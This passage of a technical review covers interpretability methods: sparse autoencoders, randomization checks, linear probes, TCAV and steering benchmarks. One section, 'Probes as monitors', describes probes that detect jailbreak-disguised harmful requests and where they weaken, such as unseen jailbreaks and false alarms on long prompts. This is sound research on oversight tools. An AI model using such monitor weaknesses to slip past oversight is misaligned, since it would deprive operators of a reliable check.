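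Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods before choosing the autoencoder, which could handle the 8 billion activation vectors they wanted to train on. They also worried that a stronger method might find features the language model cannot use, since no transformer layer solves a hard search problem on every token. An autoencoder resembles a feed-forward layer, so it should be about as good as one at extracting features.

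Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun had already applied sparse dictionaries to a transformer in 2021, so Olshausen, one of the originators of sparse coding, also took part in its move to language. The mathematics needed almost no change, but the results became harder to judge. Researchers can look directly at a dictionary of image patterns, but they have to describe a direction in a language model's activations from the texts that activate it. This carries the same risks as describing a neuron from its strongest examples.

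### What the first large dictionaries contained

The transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* had one layer with 512 feed-forward neurons. Bricken's group trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on it and focused on one with 4,096.

One of a few latents examined in detail responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The latent is inactive on some Arabic text, including the prefix for "the", which activates another Arabic latent.

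No neuron responds specifically to Arabic as the latent does. When the researchers looked through the 20 strongest examples for every neuron, they found only one example in Arabic. The neuron whose activations best matched the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also trained a dictionary on a second transformer, which had the same training data but different random starting weights. It contained a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. This is modest evidence for universality, because the two models differed only in their starting weights.

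The researchers chose these cases because simple rules can identify Arabic letters or strings of DNA, so the cases don't show what a typical latent is like. For a broader test, they gave Anthropic's Claude descriptions of latents and neurons and had it pick out tokens that each one makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

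Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, kept 94.5%. Some of the latents that contribute to these figures may have no clear meaning, so the share of the layer that people understand could be lower.

Larger dictionaries also divided the text more finely. In a dictionary with 512 latents, one responded to base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Three latents did so when the dictionary had 4,096. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that decoded to ordinary text, a pattern the researchers did not see at first. A description of "the base64 feature" therefore depends on the size of the dictionary.

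In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model, which has no natural units to inspect. The latents included one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise.

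According to *Mono Semanticity in Claude 3 Sonnet*, a set of notes on the work, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and some latents responded to the same thing in different languages and in images. The researchers could also steer the model by raising a latent's activation and putting the altered reconstruction back into the residual stream. But larger dictionaries had a larger share of latents that were never active, so the dictionary with 34 million latents had fewer than 34 million features.

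This work showed that sparse autoencoders can run on models larger than toy models. It did not establish how much of the structure they extracted came from the language model's training, since text has plenty of structure before any model processes it.

### The randomization test on dictionaries

Heap and colleagues put this question to the open Pythia models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of each trained model and of three random versions:

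- one with every weight matrix, including the embeddings, replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance
- one with the same replacement but the learned embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step

A control experiment replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated inputs.

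One of Meta's Llama models wrote a description of each of 100 latents per autoencoder, based on examples. The researchers then gave it texts with some tokens marked, and it judged whether these were the tokens that activated the latent. They summarized its accuracy as an area under a curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgments.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in layer after layer, while the control stayed near 0.5. Measures of reconstruction quality followed a similar pattern. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. The gap may have narrowed in larger models because their dictionaries were also larger, with 64 latents for every entry of the stream, and a large dictionary has room for separate latents for individual words. Heap and colleagues did not establish the cause.

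The latents differed more than their scores did. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent active only on the word "file" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8 = 2.08. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way, so their latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

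If a latent in a random network is active exactly when the text contains "file", then "the word 'file'" is an accurate description of it and should get a high score. But that score doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

The edges in saliency maps from random networks similarly came from the photograph. In text, the structure starts with the tokens, and random weights may not destroy it. Suppose a random matrix turns each vector (x₁, x₂) from the earlier example into (x₁ + x₂, 2x₂). Korean text stays at (1, 0), citations move to (0.37, 1.73) and web requests to (−1.37, −1.73). Each feature still has its own direction, so a sparse dictionary can describe the vectors well.

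Heap and colleagues ran a similar experiment with three sparse features compressed into two dimensions and passed through a small random network with ReLUs. The outputs still lay along distinct arms, with fewer points between the arms than before, so the random network may have sharpened the sparse structure as well as preserved it. In a larger experiment, they gave random networks dense noise instead of sparse data, and autoencoders could describe the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs were sparse. They left open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

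Their study covers one family of models and mainly one dataset. It also suggests that the problem should be worst for features visible in the input, such as individual words. Karvonen and colleagues had found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from ones with random weights. A knight fork depends on where several pieces stand, so a random network is unlikely to produce a direction for it.

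### Dictionaries with random parts

Heap's group randomized the model under study, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They also built artificial activations from known features to check directly whether an autoencoder had found those features.

#### Artificial data with known answers

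The artificial vectors had 100 entries and were sums of features from a set of 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its size and sparsity matched the data exactly. The researchers measured reconstruction by the explained variance:

1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the data)

They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

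In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. On this version, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which arranges latents in a hierarchy, each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while the plain TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9%.

In the more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so an autoencoder can keep that error low without learning them.

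The three directions at 120 degrees show how a wrong dictionary can give a good reconstruction. A dictionary whose directions lie exactly halfway between the true ones can reconstruct all three features perfectly, even though none of its entries has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any of them. For example, the Korean direction (1, 0) is the sum of the entries (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). This dictionary needs two active latents per feature instead of one, so the sparsity penalty would favor the true dictionary in this small case. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, far more combinations are possible.

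Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves less room for such substitutes. They also suggest that the success is an artifact of the simple data, because TopK had no clear advantage over partly random versions of itself on a real language model. That inference is weak because they had no list of true features for the real model, only the scores that they argue cannot identify a good dictionary. TopK might have recovered more real features without visibly changing those scores.

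#### A real model

The main language-model experiment trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at layer 12. It compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, so only the encoder can learn when each latent should be active. A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate a latent, and training adjusts only the latent's threshold and decoder direction. A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

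In the main comparison, the restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for full training. The interpretability score measures how accurately GPT-4o mini used a description of a latent to tell texts that activate it from texts that don't. For sparse probing, the researchers picked the one latent that best separated texts with a property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measured how well it classified new texts.

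Another test, causal editing, transfers latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged. The best restricted version scored 0.73, and full training scored 0.72.

Each headline figure is from the restricted version that did best on that measure. The table shows the BatchTopK versions separately and uses the better of two random starts for each frozen version.

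| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches full training on every test. The frozen decoder nearly matches it on probing but scores only 0.56 on editing, compared with 0.72 for full training. An edit that changed nothing would average 0.5 on that test, with 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, so the frozen decoder gains only 0.06 over doing nothing, while full training gains 0.22. The frozen encoder also does much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

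The soft-frozen decoder comes closest overall, and its directions are less random than the name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any other direction, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this model's stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature closely, but a similarity of 0.6 might be enough to be useful. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to about 0.3. Probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so the freedom to move does not fully explain the high scores.

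The large number of directions probably explains much of the probing result. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will happen to separate positive from negative reviews, and the test uses only the best one. In 30 comparisons across three model layers, with three training runs each, full training was still significantly better 21 times on probing, 20 times on editing and all 30 times on explained variance.

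These experiments also test something different from Heap's. The activations came from a trained language model, so they contained learned structure even when the dictionary was random. A high score for a frozen decoder shows that learning the directions added little to that score, but not that a random model would also contain what the latents describe.

### Evidence about individual latents

Both groups leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find something real. Heap and colleagues say that trained models may contain features beyond those in random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate the method.

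A trained model and a random model can have the same average score even when their latents respond to different kinds of things. Suppose 100 latents from a random model each respond to one word and have descriptions that score 0.9. In a trained model, 50 latents respond to single words and have descriptions that score 0.95, and the other 50 respond to abstract things such as sarcasm and have descriptions that score 0.85, because sarcasm is harder to recognize. Both models average 0.9, and the abstract latents, which researchers most want to find, lower the trained model's average.

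Bricken and colleagues had already compared their one-layer model with a random version, made by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. Many latents of the shuffled model responded to single tokens such as "span" and "file". Others were active on arbitrary-looking parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They judged this by reading examples, but Heap and colleagues report that automatic scores also separated the original and shuffled models effectively. This result and the wider gap in the smallest Pythia model suggest that the test can distinguish trained from random networks under some conditions, but they offer little reassurance about large models, which are the ones people most need to understand.

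Interventions provide a different kind of evidence, because an autoencoder learns only from a layer's activations, not from how the rest of the model uses them. If changing a latent changes the output as its description predicts, structure in the text alone can't easily explain the match. When Bricken's group removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the latent at its highest observed value, and the continuation matched the latent's description.

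The soft-frozen decoder's editing scores show that nearly random directions can pass a causal test too. This doesn't necessarily weaken the argument, because that test learns which of the tens of thousands of latents to transfer, and a suitable combination can make up for latents that mean little individually. Changing one latent that already has a description is a stricter test of the description. The Arabic result is also limited, because the researchers selected the latent for its clarity and because a latent's effect on the output is nearly linear in a one-layer model. Researchers have separately tested whether latents are more useful than simpler tools on practical tasks, mainly by comparing them with linear probes.

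### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The results showed apparent activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for their number. With 10,000 regions and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about 500 will appear active even when none are.

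*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that most interpretability methods have a similar problem. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits have all yielded plausible explanations of random networks. The paper relies on Heap's results for sparse autoencoders, and its own experiments use probes.

The first remedy is a general form of the randomization test. A researcher applies the whole method to the trained network and to B random ones, and calculates

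p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT much better than chance, but no layer's result was significant when compared with 100 randomly re-initialized copies of BERT. Much of the sentiment information was available from the words, even after they had passed through random layers.

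Researchers can also compare the trained model with a copy that has one block of layers randomized, to test whether that block contributed, or with a partly trained model, to see what appeared later in training. The choice of score matters just as much as the choice of comparison. The latents of the largest Pythia model would probably fail the test with Heap's description scores, but they might pass it in later layers if scored by the spread of their activation over tokens.

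The paper treats this as a weak test because several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. In its example, two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher sets one component to 0, the other still reproduces the output, so a circuit with only A, one with only B and one with both are equally faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between the first two, which are the same size. But if she sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1. The B-only circuit would output 0, so this result rules it out, and setting B to 1 instead rules out the A-only circuit.

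Sparse dictionaries have a related problem, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Korznikov and colleagues note that mathematicians already knew this about dictionary learning in general, and cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends narrowing the set of permitted explanations in such cases, and asking for richer evidence when a network has redundant parts. It also recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, with some measure of uncertainty, instead of presenting one as the answer.

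One objection is that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. The artificial data with equally common features gives this some support, because TopK recovered the features from the same vectors on which the other designs failed. The vectors therefore contained the necessary information, and a stricter limit on active latents was enough to extract it. One possible reply is that such a limit is the kind of narrowing recommended in the paper. However, the limit worked much less well once some features were rare, and in a real model nobody has the list of true features needed to check whether it worked.

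Computing time is a more practical difficulty. According to the paper, its checks need not take long, since many random comparisons take a single run of the model or less. For a sparse autoencoder, however, each comparison with a random network also requires training a new autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each of theirs. At that rate, 20 comparisons would take ten days for a single layer of a model with about 2 billion weights.

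## Linear probes and concept directions

To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, collects examples with and without it, and trains a linear classifier to find one direction that separates the two groups of activations. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers then have to work out what each one means. Probes take much less compute to train than sparse autoencoders, and in several comparisons from 2025 they also worked better.

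### Probes in an image classifier

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate classifier on the activations h of each layer of an image model:

softmax(Wh + b)

Training a probe adjusts only the probe's own parameters, W and b, and doesn't change the network, so Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points.

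In the image model ResNet-50, a linear probe on the raw pixels got the ImageNet class wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 76% after the seventh of the 16 residual blocks, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. No layer can add information about the picture that the previous layer lacked, so the probes were measuring how easily a linear classifier can use the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a person who could escape a lion after seeing a photograph of it, but not after seeing a printout of raw data that contains even more information.

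In a small MNIST network probed before training, the linear probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers, although all the network's weights were random. A good probe score, like a sensible-looking saliency map, doesn't by itself show that the network learned anything from training.

### Testing a class for a concept

A probe can show that a layer distinguishes striped things from other things, but not whether stripes matter to the zebra score. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added this step and called the method TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors:

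1. Run photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network, and save the activations of one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
3. For each zebra photograph x, calculate the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the zebra score as a function of them.
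4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Suppose the layer has two entries and v is (0.8, 0.6). For four zebra photographs, the gradients are (2, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0.5, 0). The sensitivities are 1.0, 1.4, −0.2 and 0.4. The TCAV score is 0.75 because three of the four are positive, regardless of their size. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which studies attacks on such tools, describes a version that averages the sensitivities, giving 0.65 here.

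Any two sets of photographs produce some direction, even if both sets are random. A random direction of (0.6, −0.8) would give a TCAV score of 0.5 in this example, but a meaningless direction can also score close to 0 or 1. This can happen when all the zebra gradients point roughly the same way, because the sensitivity to almost any direction then has the same sign for every zebra. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, each time against a new random set, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, the "dotted" concept scored high for zebras but failed this test.

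A concept can pass this test with a negligible effect, because with 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is already significant. The concept photographs also stay the same in every run, so if most of the striped things in them are animals, the direction will partly represent animals all 500 times. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, which showed how much a direction can pick up from its examples.

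They also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained networks on them, and then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched how much each network had relied on the captions. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But someone has to think of the caption before testing for it with TCAV, and in the later user study, only TCAV users who had been warned beforehand rejected a faulty model.

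### What a successful probe leaves open

Researchers hardly had to change linear probing for text, since it requires only activations and labels. But they found that the results can be misleading in a new way, because words recur far more exactly than patches of a photograph do, and a probe can memorize the label for each word.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorize. They studied ELMo, a language model older than BERT, with probes that predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus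 its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags but far better at memorizing random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones, can also change how layers rank. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may score well because probes can more easily identify the word from it.

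*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one tag, so the best possible model just memorizes each word's tag. Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones, can also misjudge a probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe got 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the way to check a probe.

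A linear probe can do well on control tasks and still detect information the model doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two entries. The first tracks whether a review is positive, the second tracks whether it mentions a date, and later layers read only the first. A probe can detect dates perfectly and with high selectivity, although the second entry has no effect on the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a mismatch between measurement and claim, because the researcher measures what a linear classifier can decode but reports what the network computes. Testing whether the model uses a direction requires changing the activations along it and checking whether the output changes.

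### Adding the direction back in

Steering makes that change. While the model writes, a program adds a multiple of a direction w to the residual stream:

h → h + αw

If the direction w represents baseball and the model uses it, steering with a large enough α should make the model write about baseball. TCAV measures how an infinitesimal step along the direction would change one score, whereas steering takes a large step and lets the model write a whole answer.

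The direction that best detects a concept may work poorly for steering. Let c be 1 if the text is about baseball and 0 otherwise, and let n be something unrelated that varies from text to text. Suppose the stream has two entries, c + n and n. The best linear probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives exactly c, so its direction is (1, −1). But texts about baseball differ from other texts, on average, by (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) adds baseball but also lowers the second entry, which changes the value of n that the rest of the model receives.

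A simpler method, called the difference in means, avoids this. It subtracts the average activation over examples without the concept from the average over examples with it, which gives (1, 0) if n has the same average in both groups. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the same reason for reading a sparse autoencoder's features from its decoder directions rather than its encoder, and cites a 2014 paper on brain imaging for the argument.

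### 500 concepts in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on detection and steering, using two instruction-following Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. For each of two layers per model, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained each concept, and 144 examples per concept served as training data. The detection test also included texts that use a related word in another sense, such as a text about the card game bridge for a concept about bridges over water.

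To measure steering, the researchers had each steered model answer ordinary instructions. A language model judged whether the answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give a combined score of 1.5, while a single 0 makes the combined score 0. The researchers chose the steering strength using half the instructions and scored the methods on the other half. The table shows averages over the four layers. The detection score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

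| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but near the bottom at steering, as expected from the example with c and n. Prompting, which here means asking the model in words to include the concept, steered best by a wide margin. An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so the sparse autoencoder's average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six of its answers was acceptable on all three counts. By similar arithmetic, at least 45% of the answers from prompting were acceptable.

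A detection score of 0.94 is weak evidence that a method found something in Gemma, because a classifier that only counted the words in each text, without using Gemma, scored 0.914. The vocabulary of the synthetic texts evidently revealed the concepts. Integrated gradients (0.426) and gradient times input (0.246), two gradient methods adapted from saliency maps, did worse than guessing.

The two rows for sparse autoencoders differ only in how the researchers picked the latent. In the first, they used the latent whose Neuronpedia description supplied the concept. In the second, they used the training examples to find the latent that best matched the concept, which raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Much of the poor detection score in the first row therefore came from inaccurate descriptions rather than a lack of suitable latents.

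Jørgensen and Hansen got better steering from sparse autoencoders by labelling the latents differently. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched each latent to the tags of the posts in which it was active. They kept the 50 best matches and found a suitable steering strength for each. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents came close to Wu's score for LoRA, though it still scored below prompting. When they steered with 100 random latents labelled with their Neuronpedia descriptions, the results were about as poor as Wu's.

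This is good evidence that the descriptions held sparse autoencoders back in AxBench, but the LoRA score is not directly comparable because it comes from Wu's concepts. Prompting also did better on the forum tags than on those concepts, so the tags may be easier. Keeping only the 50 best matches also improves the sparse autoencoders' results, but the concept a user wants may not be among them. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting has an advantage as a baseline because these models were trained to follow instructions.

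### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Sparse autoencoders might still help with probing when labels are few or unreliable. If a latent for the right concept already exists, a probe on a handful of latents has fewer weights to fit than one on thousands of raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball.

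"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested whether adding probes built on sparse autoencoder latents improves on ordinary probes alone. The ordinary probes were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token. Each sparse probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with only the ordinary methods to choose from and once with the sparse probes included. This prevents a common mistake, in which a researcher tries many sparse autoencoders, reports the best test score and credits the method with what was partly luck.

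Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose a probing method for each of 113 tasks. With plenty of balanced data, they chose sparse probes on 14 tasks, and adding sparse probes to the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test score. They then reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or gave random wrong labels to up to half of the examples. Sparse probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any level of difficulty. Because wrong labels also make the validation data unreliable, the wrong-label tests compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression.

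On eight tasks, the researchers also changed the kind of input between training and testing, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Sparse probes often performed worse than logistic regression on the changed inputs. Descriptions of the latents helped explain some of these failures. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English text, and the eight latents chosen for it included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. When OpenAI's o1 ranked the latents by relevance and the researchers kept only the most relevant, the score on changed inputs rose by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another.

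*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising at first but lost their advantage once the researchers had worked hard on a simpler method. Probing tasks are a fair test of practical value but a poor test of whether the latents are real, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries score almost as well on sparse probing as trained ones.

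### Probes as monitors

A probe adds little computation to a deployed model, because the model already computes the activations and the probe needs little more than a dot product. An operator could use one to flag harmful requests, but people trying to evade it will write requests unlike those in its training set.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this kind on Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to detect harmful intent, even when it was disguised by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The 4,046 training examples included four jailbreaks. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks. Both sets also included harmless requests involving harmful-looking text, such as requests to count its words (in training) or put it in capital letters (in the test).

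Ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. A single sparse autoencoder latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents could, and they also worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the new jailbreaks when it used the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, which suggests that the reconstruction loses some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe may have combined many other concepts. After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

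The result is encouraging for monitors, but two new jailbreaks are a small sample of what attackers might try. A probe can also do well on ranking measures such as the area under the curve and still raise many false alarms. Suppose harmless prompts score 1, harmful ones score 3, and the operator flags everything above 2. If the probe takes the highest score over all tokens, which worked best for Smith's team, longer prompts have more chances of a high score. On long prompts, harmless text might score 2.5 and harmful text 4. The probe would still rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one, but it would flag all the long harmless prompts.

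*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tests difference-in-means directions on held-out data. This makes memorization less of a concern, so the paper compares the results with two other controls, one with randomized labels and one with randomized directions. The two controls' scores differ more in spread than in average. A probe that scores 0.70 against a control average of 0.50 is four standard deviations above it if the standard deviation is 0.05, but only 1.3 if it is 0.15. If a direction depends on its prompt as much as the title implies, an operator should retest a monitor whenever the prompt format changes.

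### Concepts nobody has named

All the simple methods need someone to name the concept first, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders have the advantage of not needing this. Bricken's latent for base64-encoded text is a good example, since the researchers would hardly have thought to train a probe for it.

Smith and colleagues found through their sparse probes that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and they removed the differences before the main comparison. This probably helped the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned to detect the brackets. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also expose such problems in their own datasets, and Smith's team thinks it could have found the brackets without sparse autoencoders, given more time. Sparse autoencoders have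 the clearest advantage when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. Once she can name the pattern, she can collect examples and train a probe.

### Features with more than one dimension

The linear direction has probably lasted best of the ideas shared by interpretability research on vision and language models. The same simple mathematics works on ResNet-50 and on Gemma, and at detection it beats a newer method that needs much more compute. Language researchers deserve part of the credit, because they used probes before vision researchers did, and Kim and colleagues cite work from 2013 on directions in word vectors. Linear directions have worked better for reading concepts from a model than for steering it.

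Some properties can't be represented by a single direction. An example from vision is the orientation of a curve. As a curve rotates, different curve detectors in InceptionV1 become active in turn, and after a full turn the first is active again. Moving one way along a line never leads back to the starting point, so a line can't capture this cycle. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the idea of concepts as linear directions is contested, and cite Crabbé and van der Schaar's 2022 proposal to generalize concept activation vectors to regions.

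A probe can work well on such a feature without revealing its shape. If a language model placed the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), a probe along the Monday direction would read 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days, so it would detect Monday perfectly. But Thursday would be at (−0.90, 0.43), and adding the Monday direction would move it to (0.10, 0.43), which is less than half as far from the centre and points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. To turn Thursday into Monday, a researcher would have to rotate the vector within the plane of the circle, so she would need to find both dimensions.

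## Tests of transfer between architectures and model versions

When a developer replaces a model, engineers can use the same method to train a new probe or sparse autoencoder on the new model's activations, or they can apply the one they already have. In both cases, the evidence that the tool worked comes from the old model. Suppose a probe detected harmful requests with a score of 0.95 on last year's model. A probe trained the same way on this year's model is a different classifier, so engineers have to measure its score again. The old probe might also work on the new activations, but they have to test that too.

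### Retraining with another random seed

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random initial weights. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated most with its own over 100 million tokens.

They then repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons, to measure how much correlation appears anyway, and subtracted this baseline from each neuron's score. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the mixtures, has an excess correlation of 0.6. They called neurons above 0.5 universal, but noted that this threshold is arbitrary.

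Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.27%) counted as universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The researchers had chosen the conditions most favourable to finding matches, so models that differ in more than their seed would probably share fewer neurons. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. For example, one is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another is active in medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of such neurons remain universal at later stages of training, and that removing them makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

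A description of one neuron seldom applies to any neuron in a retrained copy of the model. The two models may still share many features, because a feature that one neuron represents in the original may be spread over many neurons in the copy.

### From a base model to its chat version

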